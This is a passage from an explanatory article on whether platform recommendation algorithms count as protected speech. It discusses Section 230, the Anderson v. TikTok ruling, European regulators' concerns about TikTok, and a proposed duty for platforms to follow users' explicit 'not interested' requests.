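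A platform that defends its ranking as speech also risks losing another defence, Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court considered the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried a dangerous challenge that TikTok had recommended to her. The court held that if recommendations are TikTok's own expression, Section 230 does not protect the company from liability for them. Other courts have interpreted the law as giving platforms broader protection.

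European law allows more restrictions on expression, provided they are proportionate, but the worry remains. Commission officials stressed that the TikTok case was not about removing content, but they singled out subjects, such as sadness and body image, that they consider harmful in large amounts. Someone whose husband has just died may want fifty videos about grief, and an official has no obvious way of knowing that ten would be better for her.

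A requirement to follow users' explicit requests avoids this difficulty, because it applies equally to grief, football and politics. It would still restrict a platform that wanted to recommend something its users had declined, and a magazine with strong opinions might reasonably object to such a rule. The objection is less persuasive from a company that offers users a "not interested" button and, after a while, stops acting on what they told it.
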